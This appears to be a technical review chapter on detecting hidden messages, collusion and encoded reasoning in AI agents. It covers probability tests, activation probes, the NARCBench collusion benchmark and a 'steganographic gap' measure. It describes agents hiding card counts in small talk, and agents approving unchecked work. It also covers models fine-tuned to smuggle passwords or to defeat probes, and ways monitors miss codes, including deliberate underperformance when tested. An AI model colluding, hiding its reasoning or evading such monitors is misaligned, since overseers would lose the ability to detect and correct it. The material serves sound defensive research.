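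Fleshman measured the effect on six models by comparing two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and the A6000. The total variation distance between their probabilities was 0.8% to 1.4% per token. This is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to make the two distributions equal. The difference was about as large on a single GPU between writing a text token by token and scoring the finished text in one pass. Every test described here scores finished text, so a mismatch of this size is present even if the operator has the right model and the right chip. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation is large for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and small near 0 and 1. The middle range is also where a sender has a real choice between tokens.

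In the worst case, a rounding error of 1% per token would ruin the z-score. If rounding always moved 1% of the probability from the support agent's most likely action to its least likely one, the average log-probability would fall by 0.035 per choice. That drop is too small to detect over 80 choices, but over 10,000 it gives a z-score of −4.7. Real rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-8B on two types of GPU, its average log-probability was −0.38 on both. However, they did find small but consistent differences between GPU types with this kind of measure, and pooling enough choices would magnify them.

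Repeating the draw is more sensitive, because a rounding error can change which of two closely matched tokens wins. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues counted the innocent mismatches in 250 responses from each model:

| Model | Tokens that differ | Responses with at least one difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% |

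A rule that treats any difference as tampering would therefore be useless. The two noisier models send each token through only some of their parameters. The researchers suspect that rounding errors sometimes change which parameters a token goes through, but four models are too few to confirm this.

Companies can remove the noise if they control the hardware and software tightly enough. *EigenAI* (2026), written by the developers of a service that sells repeatable model output, reports that 10,000 runs on two H100 machines matched bit for bit. A different type of GPU still changed the models' scores by about one part in ten million, so the service needs a separate group of verifying machines for each type.

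### A wrong prompt, temperature or version

Mistakes in the log can have much larger effects than rounding. Suppose the support agent sent no hidden message but ran at a temperature of 2, which the operator logged as 1. Its 80 choices would have an average z-score of −4.5, nearly the same as the −4.8 for the hidden message, so the operator couldn't tell the two causes apart from the score alone. If the true temperature were 0.5, the average would be +4.1. If it were 1.1, the average would be only −0.6 over 80 choices but −7.2 over 10,000.

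Karvonen and colleagues made such mistakes deliberately. Their reference settings were a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 and a fixed seed. They changed one thing at a time and scored the resulting texts as if nothing had changed. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, with about 700,000 to 800,000 tokens per row. The last column gives the share of tokens that the reference settings would have excluded.

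| What had changed | Tokens matching the seed | Average log-probability | "Impossible" tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | −0.38 | 0.05% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 98% | −0.40 | 0.59% |
| Top-p 0.85 | 97% | −0.31 | 0.00% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 92% | −0.40 | 0.85% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits, temperature 0.89 | 92% | −0.37 | 0.51% |
| Different seed | 79% | −0.38 | 0.05% |

Even with everything correct, one token in 2,000 had a computed probability of zero because rounding had moved it just outside the top-p limit. Its log-probability is then minus infinity, so the operator has to cap the penalty to prevent a single rounding error from determining the result.

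The wrong temperature and the compressed weights give the same average log-probability. Lowering the compressed model's temperature brings its average back close to the reference. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced detectors that use only the average to near chance, but detectors that used the seed still identified the compressed model. Using a different seed leaves the average unchanged, but about a fifth of the tokens no longer match. A distribution-preserving message should look much like the different-seed case in the last row.

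Knowing the sampling seed doesn't make every change detectable. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted several hardware set-ups as honest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, their standard test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 even with 10,000 tokens, but the average log-probability could. With matched hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough. An operator is therefore better off running both tests.

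A wrong prompt distorts the test at particular words. Suppose the system prompt asks for British spelling and the log omits that instruction. The model may have given "colour" a probability of 95% when it wrote the message, while the operator's second run gives it 2%. Five such words, added to 80 otherwise ordinary choices, lower the z-score by about 2.8. The missing text can also come from software rather than an operator. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public in November 2025. Two differed from the reference, probably in large part because their software wrapped each request in an older template with an older system prompt.

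With a wrong version of the model, the direction of the error is hard to foresee. If the text comes from a model with probabilities q_i and the operator scores it with p_i, the average gap at each position is

Σ_i (q_i − p_i) log p_i

The gap is negative if the true source often produces words to which the scoring model gives low probability, and positive if it produces the scoring model's most likely words more often than the scoring model would. In the second case, a hidden message that lowers the log-probability could bring the score back towards zero, and the operator would miss the message.

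An operator who knows the model version has changed can correct for it by scoring with the new model, without retraining a classifier on thousands of stego texts. The test still needs some trusted text to establish the normal level of noise. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 250 innocent responses for each model, and warn that a change in the prompts or the serving software may require new ones.

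### Who can run these tests

Both kinds of test need the model's weights or something very close to them. A company that hosts its own model has the weights and the hidden reasoning, and can choose to record the seeds. Users of an open model can also run the tests if they host it themselves, but customers of a closed model usually can't. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues checked three providers' documentation in August 2026 and found that Anthropic's interface had no field for log-probabilities, OpenAI's list of features for GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them, and Google was phasing them out for Gemini 3.

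An interface that returns the probability of each written token isn't enough to calculate μ and σ, which depend on all the tokens that the model could have written. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the full distribution. Another option is to score the text with a different model. Bao and colleagues found that this was only slightly worse at telling machine text from human writing. With text from five open models, the average AUROC was 0.989 when they scored it with the model that wrote it and 0.968 with a stand-in. A stand-in is much less suitable for detecting hidden messages, because the difference between two models is likely to be larger than the shift caused by embedding a message.

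A third party that watches agents from several companies is in the weakest position, because it would need every company's weights, system prompts and settings, and notice of every update. In a conversation between two companies' agents, each company could score its own agent's messages and report the result, but the third party would have to trust both reports. Cryptographic proofs could in theory replace that trust by showing that a company ran the right model correctly. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds of computation per token for models of the Llama 2 generation, which is too slow for ordinary traffic.

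## Probes that read a model's internal activations

Comparing a message with the model's own probabilities can't expose a code that the model itself is likely to write, such as the one the GPT-5.6 Sol agents used in Dineen and colleagues' game. A company that holds the weights can also examine the model's activations, the several thousand numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a token. If these numbers differ between an agent that is passing on a secret and one that isn't, a simple classifier may detect the difference even when the text looks ordinary.

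### What a probe measures

The usual classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations at one layer and one token, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a text's activations lie along it.

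Suppose a model had only two activations, with honest messages at (1, 1) and secretive ones at (3, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 2 separates them perfectly. Now suppose a second model stores the same information with the two activations swapped, so honest messages are at (1, 1) and secretive ones at (1, 3). The old probe gives both kinds a score of 1 and misses every secretive message, because the difference is now in the second activation, which the probe ignores.

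Real models differ in this way because training starts from random values, and nothing makes two models use the same activation for the same purpose. The number of activations per layer often differs too. Qwen3-32B has 5,120 and GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 4,096, so a probe built for one will run on the other. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) points out that two models can organise the same number of activations differently, so the probe's scores may mean nothing.

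### Translating a probe for another model

An operator can refit the probe on labelled examples from the new model or translate the old one. To translate it, the operator runs the same texts through both models and finds the matrix M and offset c that best predict the old model's activations from the new model's:

h_old ≈ M h_new + c

Substituting this into the probe's formula gives new weights, Mᵀw, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes. In the two-number example, M swaps the coordinates, so the weights (1, 0) become (0, 1), which is correct for the second model. The texts need no labels, so the operator doesn't have to collect hidden messages from the new model.

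Translated probes vary in how well they work. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes moved from a very small model, Pythia-70m, to the slightly larger Pythia-160m worked reasonably well on most datasets, but those for code and language datasets did not until the researchers retrained them. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that simple probes based on the difference between two groups' average activations transferred best. It also found that a closer match between two models' activations did not mean better transfer, so an operator can't judge a translated probe by how well M fits.

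Bakker and Louizos describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred fixed example texts, called anchors, rather than fitting a map. Swapping or rotating the axes doesn't change these angles, so a probe trained on them might work on any model that has processed the same anchors.

On average, the anchored probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance when applied to another model, but the loss depended on the task. For recognising unsafe replies in the BeaverTails dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.95 with a matched probe to 0.86 with a transferred one. For identifying the correct answer to a two-choice question, it stayed at 0.96 on one set of questions and fell from 0.89 to 0.73 on another. Bakker and Louizos also found that transfer can fail even when a probe trained on the new model works well. None of these experiments involved hidden messages.

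### Updates to the same model

A new version of a model usually starts from the old one's weights, so its activations should be more similar to the old model's than an unrelated model's would be. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions of both models. The 2,520 test cases covered four monitoring tasks, six layers and twelve kinds of update.

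Storing the weights in fewer bits was nearly harmless. It lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43% of cases, or 54% when the model's weights were also compressed, and it pushed about one probe in seven below an AUROC of 0.70. The tasks differed a great deal:

| What the probe looks for | Median AUROC before | Median change | Cases with a drop of 0.05 or more |
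|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests among harmless lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |

Probes that were weaker at the start lost more performance. Geometry may explain part of this. If an update rotates the relevant direction by 60 degrees, the old probe measures only half of the gap between the two groups. With bell curves of equal width, halving a gap of 4 standard deviations lowers the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.92, while halving a gap of 1 lowers it from 0.76 to 0.64. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a case like the larger gap, where safety probes still worked on successor models whose safety direction had rotated. Duan offers another explanation for the personal-data probes, that some of the updates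 had retrained the model's handling of personal data. If geometry matters, a probe for a faint trace of a hidden message would be among the first to fail.

Most of Duan's probes read the prompt just before the model replied. In a smaller check on 12 cases, probes that read the model's replies lost 0.08 AUROC, compared with 0.03 for those that read prompts. A monitor for hidden messages would probably need to read the replies.

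The information usually survives fine-tuning. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a further test, translation with unlabelled text repaired all 111 probes that needed it, but Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its loss or reached a score of 0.70. However, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe a concurrent study in which this kind of repair sometimes made a probe worse. Their own experiments show that a probe can still rank texts correctly after an update even when its fixed threshold fails.

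Longer training can degrade probes more. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Rotating the activations back undid only about half of the change, so methods that assume a pure rotation may not be enough.

### NARCBench and HELIOS

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, applied probes to groups of agents. They built a benchmark called NARCBench and a statistical framework, HELIOS, for deciding whether some unknown subgroup is colluding. NARCBench has three environments, each with four agents:

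- In Core, a committee discusses a decision, such as which patient should receive a liver, and then votes. In half of the 100 runs, two agents have secret orders to steer the vote and a private channel in which to plan. The researchers discarded 14 of the 50 collusion runs because the agents had not really colluded.
- Transfer has six other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. Two agents might, for example, try to get a security flaw past the reviewers.
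- Stego is a blackjack game. One agent counts cards and hides the count in small talk, and its partner adjusts its bets accordingly. Each pair invents its own code. In one, a complaint about the weather meant that the count was bad and the partner should sit out.

Rose and colleagues used four open-weight models and trained a separate probe on each one's Core runs, to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones. They then applied each probe, without retraining, to the same model's activations in the other two environments. The probe scores each agent, and HELIOS combines the four scores or sets of activations into one number for the group. The table shows five ways of doing this and their AUROC on Stego:

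| Method | What it calculates | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Deception Split | average of the top two scores minus average of the bottom two | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | classifier using the scores' mean, range, variance and split | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
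| Sorted Concatenation | classifier using all four agents' activations, ordered by score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | average similarity between pairs of agents' activations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

If four agents score 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and −0.1, Peak Suspicion gives 2.1 and Deception Split gives 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8. Rose and colleagues prove that, for independent, normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, Deception Split is equivalent to comparing the best explanation with a colluding pair to the best one without. The logarithm of their likelihood ratio is the split squared, divided by 2σ². With σ = 1, a split of 1.8 means the scores are about five times as likely under the best explanation with collusion. Innocent groups also get ratios above 1, because the method picks the most suspicious pair after seeing the scores.

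Deception Split stays the same if a new source model shifts every agent's score by the same amount. For example, if the new model adds 1 to every score, Peak Suspicion rises from 2.1 to 3.1, but Deception Split is still 1.8. This works only if all the agents run on the same model and the probe's direction still tracks deception.

The best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on Stego, but that method varied between models. Activation Alignment came first on GPT-OSS and last on DeepSeek. No method scored above 0.77 on all four models, so an operator who picked a method based on the old model could get poor results on the new one, even after refitting the probe. Rose and colleagues expected something like this, since no single test is known to be best for every size of colluding group and strength of signal.

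Transfer was harder. The best methods reached 0.88 on Qwen, 0.93 on Llama, 0.86 on DeepSeek and 0.72 on GPT-OSS. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method on Llama caught only 38% of the collusion. When the number of agents doubled to eight, with two still colluding, Qwen's results were between 0.45 and 0.64 on Transfer but stayed near 1.00 on Stego.

The Stego results also come from only 20 collusion runs and 20 honest runs per model. A detector that flags none of 20 honest runs could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, so this sample is too small to show how the detector would perform at a 1% false-alarm rate.

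Monitors that read only the text did worse than the probes unless they were told what to look for. A Qwen3-32B monitor caught one of the 20 colluding groups. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 when given examples from Core, roughly the data the probes were trained on. It caught all 20 when given a description of the card-counting threat and examples of it with different codes. It raised no false alarms in either case.

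### A new task or a new model

In NARCBench, only the colluding agents had instructions to be secretive, so the probes may detect those instructions, or an agent's awareness of them, instead of the hidden message. Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions and checked that a probe could not separate two random groups of honest agents. But neither group had those instructions, so the check doesn't rule out this explanation.

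Collusion that nobody asked for is a better test of the probes. Rose and colleagues used an environment called Verdict, in which two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. A bug prevents the agents from sending enough information for a proper review, but they approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds and openly mentioned coordinating in only two of those. Probes trained on Qwen's Core runs and applied to Qwen agents in Verdict had an AUROC of 0.73 with Sorted Concatenation and 0.64 with Activation Alignment. The other three methods performed at chance. Some of the approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion, so the probes may have had nothing to detect in those rounds.

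All of the tests so far changed the environment but not the model. Rose and colleagues ran only one test across models. They trained probes on Qwen3-32B in Core and applied them to GPT-OSS-120B in a simulation based on the July incident at OpenAI, in which agents could share a solution on a message board. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74.

Rose and colleagues call their test of a collusion probe across Qwen and GPT-OSS exploratory, and it provides almost no evidence about whether such a probe can move between models. The environment changed along with the model, and only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution. To make the probe fit, the researchers also cut Qwen's 5,120 dimensions to the 2,880 of GPT-OSS, although there is no reason to expect the remaining dimensions to correspond. One of the better results, 0.71, came from Activation Alignment, which compares agents with each other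 and doesn't use the probe's direction.

### Finding secrets in an altered model

Organizations can also use probes to test a model before deploying it. Suppose a bank downloads an open model that an attacker has fine-tuned to take passwords from its prompts and hide them in its public replies. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, argue that the statistics of the text don't help much in detecting this, because innocent fine-tuning changes them too. They found that linear probes could recover the secret from the later layers up to 33% more accurately in altered models than in unmodified ones.

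Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, extended the test to five models. They trained each model to hide a four-character secret in 32 tokens, one bit per token. Because the researchers chose the secrets, they could train probes to predict them from the activations and measure how close the predictions came. They used a linear probe and a small neural network.

The researchers set each threshold by running the whole procedure on the unmodified base model and allowing a false-alarm rate of 5%. They flagged the altered model only if it exceeded the threshold at every layer they checked.

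| Model | Replies carrying the complete secret | Linear probe | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | detected | detected |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | detected | missed |
| Ministral-8B | 61.5% | detected | detected |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.5% | missed | detected |
| Phi-4-14B | 37.5% | detected | detected |

Each type of probe missed one model that the other caught, so together they caught all five. But these are matched detectors, with a new probe and threshold for every model, so the results don't show that a threshold from Qwen would work on Llama. The 5% figure is also for unmodified models, and innocent fine-tuning might make secrets easier or harder to read. An operator checking a fine-tuned model for secrets would therefore do well to also compare it with some innocently fine-tuned versions.

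Developers can also train models to defeat such probes, as Westphal and colleagues did with all five models. They then restored detection by changing the test prompts. They theorized that these models mix the secret with incidental differences in how people phrase requests, so prompts with almost no such differences should make it readable again. They used 6,000 prompts of the form "Can you help me … my …?", varying only the two missing parts. As these prompts replaced the more varied ones in each test batch of 2,000, the secret became easier to read, and both types of probe again separated all five altered models from their bases. The models still hid the complete secret in 52% to 77% of replies.

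The choice of prompts also affects how much the base model's activations reveal. When Westphal and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied only the secret, even an unmodified model's activations revealed a lot about the secret. An operator who changes the test prompts therefore has to measure the base model again on the new prompts. The method also requires an unmodified base model for comparison, and the researchers tested it against only one kind of attack.

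### Whether activations are a steadier signal than text

Activations should be steadier in some respects, because software applies the temperature and top-p after the model has calculated them. The same text therefore produces the same activations at any setting, apart from rounding, and a new temperature can affect a probe only by changing which words the model writes. The text classifiers and probability tests described earlier are much more exposed to such a change. This follows from how models work, but none of these studies measured how much worse a probe performs when the temperature changes.

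Fine-tuning also tends to move the relevant information without destroying it, as Duan's retrained probes show. But an unchanged probe is no more robust than a text classifier if it reads the wrong direction in the model's activations. Probes have the advantage for operators who can refit or translate them after every update. This requires access to the weights, so customers of closed models have to rely on the provider.

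Refitting a collusion probe also takes labelled examples of the new model colluding, which the model may not produce. In three of the six Transfer tasks, GPT-OSS-20B produced no usable collusion runs, because the agents refused or failed the researchers' checks. A model that refuses to collude when told to might still do so under pressure from its task, as the agents in Verdict may have done, and the operator would have no examples of this behaviour for training the probe. A text monitor such as Claude Sonnet 5 is less thorough but can read a new model's messages from the first day.

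Probes and probability tests also fail in different cases. A program outside the model can hide a message by choosing among the model's likely words, which may leave no sign of the secret in the activations that a probe reads.

A probe refitted at each model update seems worth using alongside the other tests when one company runs all the agents. It is much less useful when agents from different companies talk to each other. HELIOS compares the agents in a group, so every company would have to share its agents' scores or activations. Scores from probes on different models also have no common scale, so an agent might stand out only because it runs on a different model.

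## Detecting encoded reasoning without a sample of normal text

A probe for collusion needs labelled examples of collusion, and a text classifier needs innocent text. For encoded reasoning, nobody has reliably labelled examples of either. Anwar and colleagues therefore propose measuring which models the text helps, instead of judging whether it looks normal.

### Why there is no obvious sample

They argue against classical detection because it needs a sample of benign text. They say that choosing such a sample for reasoning is circular, since one must already know which reasoning is benign, and that a sample borrowed from another model may not be suitable.

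Tests that use the source model's own probabilities need very little benign text, but they miss any code that the model has learned to write. A common shortcut is to ask another language model whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible, but Anwar and colleagues object that encoded text can look ordinary.

The claim of circularity is too strong, because an operator doesn't have to judge chains of thought one by one if there is good reason to trust their source. The sample could come from a different model known to be honest, or from a checkpoint of the same model saved before the training that might have taught it to encode its reasoning. Whether either would work depends on how much honest reasoning varies.

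### How differently models reason

Some models' reasoning is odd enough to raise the question of whether it is encoded. Anwar and colleagues reprint a strangely worded passage by OpenAI's o3, which Schoen and colleagues published in 2025, and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoding. They also cite Jose (2025), who found that reasoning models sometimes write illegible chains of thought.

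Ordinary reasoning varies widely too. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on maths, science and logic questions, without asking any of the models to hide anything. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average, and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B wrote 5,716. They then gave two small models longer and longer portions of each chain and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. Reasoning by Kimi-K2-Thinking helped the small models most, while reasoning by GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, helped second least.

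Newer models may differ even more from their predecessors. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what developers have disclosed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, although its reasoning was legible and showed no spontaneous obfuscation. In a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language translations beside the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

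*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) used a custom tool to get closed models to write out their intermediate reasoning. Astra seemed to work out simple steps internally and write down only the crucial ones. If so, a detector trained on a wordier model's reasoning might wrongly flag Astra's as suspicious.

None of this shows that models are encoding their reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that hiding reasoning is much harder for models to learn than hiding messages, and that nobody has yet observed a production model reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else.

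### An honest model or an early checkpoint

A different honest model is a poor source of normal text for comparison. An eightfold difference in length between the two models' outputs could by itself determine how a classifier labels the text. If operators trust a model because it is too weak to encode its reasoning, that weakness will also make it reason differently from the model being tested.

An early checkpoint is a better choice because it shares the final model's vocabulary and much of its training. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers make this kind of comparison by testing how well a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning before and after post-training, the later stages that shape its behaviour. But the training that might teach a model to encode its reasoning also changes the length, style and quality of that reasoning in harmless ways. A detector that compares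 the two checkpoints measures these changes along with any encoding. To separate them, the operator would need honest reasoning from the fully trained model, which is unavailable here.

Choosing a checkpoint is also difficult, because one saved too late may already encode its reasoning, and an earlier one differs more from the model under suspicion. The operator can therefore get normal text only from a source other than the suspected model, which avoids the circularity but means accepting a source mismatch.

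### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues' alternative compares two readers. One is the receiver, the model suspected of understanding a code. The other is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The operator picks a task with known answers and has each model do it with and without the suspect text. The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain from the text minus the trusted model's gain:

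gap = (R_with − R_without) − (S_with − S_without)

R is the receiver's score and S is the trusted model's. Suppose the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 40% to 80% and the trusted model's from 40% to 50%. The gains are 40 and 10 points, a gap of 30. Dividing that gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three quarters of the text's value to the receiver is unavailable to the trusted model.

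For encoded reasoning, the receiver is the same model that wrote the text. Both models get the finished chain of thought and must answer without reasoning further. In theory, each gain should reflect the best use the model could make of the text, but the researchers estimate it by prompting. They count a negative gain as zero because a model could always ignore the text.

Measuring the gap does not involve the statistics of the text, so the gap can expose even a distribution-preserving scheme. Anwar and colleagues prove that the classical definition of security is a special case. Suppose the task is to say whether a text carries a message, half of the texts carry one, and the receiver is always right. If the total variation distance between covers and stego texts is 0.2, the trusted model can be right at most 60% of the time. That is 10 points better than guessing, compared with 50 for the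 receiver, so the normalised gap is 0.8. If the two kinds of text have identical statistics, the normalised gap is 1.

The gap between the two models' scores depends more on how useful the hidden message is than on how long it is. A single bit can produce a large gap if it settles a decision, while a long message unrelated to the task produces none. To measure the gap, the operator must be able to replay the text to both models and score their responses safely, and the hidden content must affect those responses during the test.

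The method also works for messages between agents. One example is the control in Dineen and colleagues' game, where the original receiver was right 98.8% of the time and a copy with no memory of earlier rounds was right about 26% of the time, a gap of about 73 points. Both readers were the same model, so a difference in ability can't explain the gap. After an update, an operator could repeat this test with a memoryless copy of the new model. However, the test only finds codes that depend on the conversation history, because a fresh copy could also read a code learned in training.

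### Experiments with planted codes

Current models are poor at encoded reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues added the codes themselves. In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-14B solved school maths problems from the GSM8k dataset. The receiver saw the original reasoning, while a second copy of the model saw a version with the numbers written out as words and some of the words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The gap was −1 point with no words in cipher, 24 with half and 59 with all. This checks that the measure responds to illegible text, but no model was using a code.

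In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B to track a coin through a series of flips. One reasoned plainly. Another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third used those words too, but could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the plain version read the four-word version's reasoning, and 0.70 when it read the two-word version's. When the two-word version read the four-word version's reasoning, the gap was only 0.29. The reading model didn't know two of the codewords in each of the last two cases, so the number of unknown words doesn't determine how much a reader can work out.

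The researchers also trained a paraphraser to close the gap by rewriting the four-word version's reasoning. The plain version's gain rose from 4 to 48 points, while the receiver's stayed at 51. An operator could use a paraphraser like this to make coded reasoning readable.

The result depends heavily on the task. In another test on GSM8k, the researchers put all the words in Rot13 but left the numerals unchanged. The gap was under 1 point when the task was to find the answer to the problem, because the trusted model could follow the numbers, but it was 45 points when the task was to spot a planted remark that the model was being tested. An operator who used only the first task would have missed the concealment.

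### How mismatch returns

The gap removes the need for a sample of normal text, but it uses the trusted model as the reference instead, and that model can also be mismatched. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a small example. A coin lands on 0 or 1, and the receiver and the trusted model both see the result plus random noise. The receiver guesses 1 whenever the number is above 0.5, and is right 69% of the time. The trusted model is too limited to learn this rule and always guesses 1, so it is right half the time. This produces a gap of 19 points even though there is no hidden message.

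A weaker trusted model can also push the gap in the other direction. These results are for plain, honest reasoning by Qwen2.5-14B, with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B as the trusted model. MMLU-Pro is a set of harder multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Receiver, without and with the text | Trusted model, without and with the text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 32%, 91% | 15%, 93% | −19 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 44%, 71% | 30%, 62% | −5 points |
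| Coin flips | 51%, 100% | 51%, 98% | +2 points |

On GSM8k, the smaller model gained more from the reasoning because it had more room to improve. This can hide encoded reasoning. The gap was still below zero when the researchers encoded a quarter of the words in Rot13. A mismatched trusted model can therefore cause both false alarms and misses, as a mismatched classifier can.

A stronger trusted model isn't always safer. In a third kind of experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaced pairs of letters while it wrote programs with a flaw that a secret input would trigger. Each reader tried to recover that input from the ciphered reasoning. The table gives results after fine-tuning on 4,000 and 6,000 examples.

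| Reader | Secrets recovered, 4,000 | Normalised gap, 4,000 | Secrets recovered, 6,000 | Normalised gap, 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (receiver) | 90% | – | 24% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 0.08 | 25% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92% | 0.06 | 27% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 0.50 | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 0.44 | 15% | 0.35 |

GPT-5 often returned an empty reply to ciphered text, perhaps because of its safety training, so its large gap partly measures its refusal to answer. With 6,000 examples, GPT-4.1 recovered slightly more secrets than the receiver but still had a positive gap, because it could guess some secrets without the reasoning.

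The normalised gap can also exaggerate a trend. With GPT-5 as the trusted model, it doubled from 0.50 to 1.00 even though the gap in points fell from 44 to 24. The receiver had become much worse at recovering secrets, which made the denominator small.

Differences in style can matter as much as differences in ability. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write summaries of loan applications that secretly encoded the applicant's nationality. Nationality alone determined the correct decision, and a reader who couldn't identify it could be right only about 70% of the time. The trusted model was trained on ordinary summaries and scored 68% on them. One code used upper-case headings for English applicants and lower-case headings for Welsh applicants. With this code, the receiver was always right, and the trusted model's accuracy fell to 48%.

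The coded summaries were also longer and more hedged than those the trusted model had trained on. When the researchers let the trusted model rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, it scored 65%. Its gap with the receiver fell from 52 to 35 points, so about a third of the original gap came from style. An honest summary in the same unfamiliar style might well have produced a gap of about 20 points, since the receiver could have reached 70% on it and the trusted model only 48%.

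Real models can also cause false alarms in other ways. GPT-OSS-120B's honest reasoning was among the least helpful to the small models in Roytburg and colleagues' tests, and a trusted model may not be able to fill in steps that Astra skips. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that meaningless filler tokens raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on synthetic reasoning tasks, and that the benefit varied among 13 frontier models. If the receiver benefits from filler and the trusted model doesn't, there is a gap between them even though the text contains no hidden message.

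Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several trusted models of different abilities. A gap that persists with highly capable trusted models is better evidence of a code, but the operator also has to read the responses, as GPT-5's empty replies show. The operator could also measure the gap on worked solutions written by people, which neither model could have encoded. This would reveal a difference in ability, but not the effect of the receiver's own style. If an operator upgrades the receiver and keeps the old trusted model, a larger gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove encoding.

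A gap of zero doesn't prove honesty either. A model that suspects it is being tested can deliberately do badly. Anwar and colleagues also prove that, for any finite list of test questions, some hidden message leaves no gap on any of them. A message can be useless until the receiver learns something that the test left out. For example, it might be only "same" or "opposite", referring to a signal that the receiver will see after deployment. Adding test questions can catch more of these messages, but not all of them.

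### Rewording the reasoning

Another test compares a model with itself, so it doesn't need a trusted model of equal ability. The operator has a language model reword the chain of thought while keeping its apparent meaning, then gives the reworded version to the original model. If performance drops, the exact wording may have carried information. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) turns this into a score based on how the rewording changes the probability that the model gives its original answer. A score near zero means the wording hardly matters, and persistently negative scores are evidence that the model depends on it.

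Anthropic uses a more elaborate version. Anwar and colleagues describe it as the only test for encoded reasoning that a leading developer had published as of April 2026. Researchers collect reasoning from the trained model and paraphrase it. They then fine-tune one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If both do equally well on new problems, Anthropic concludes that the model's ability does not depend on encoded reasoning.

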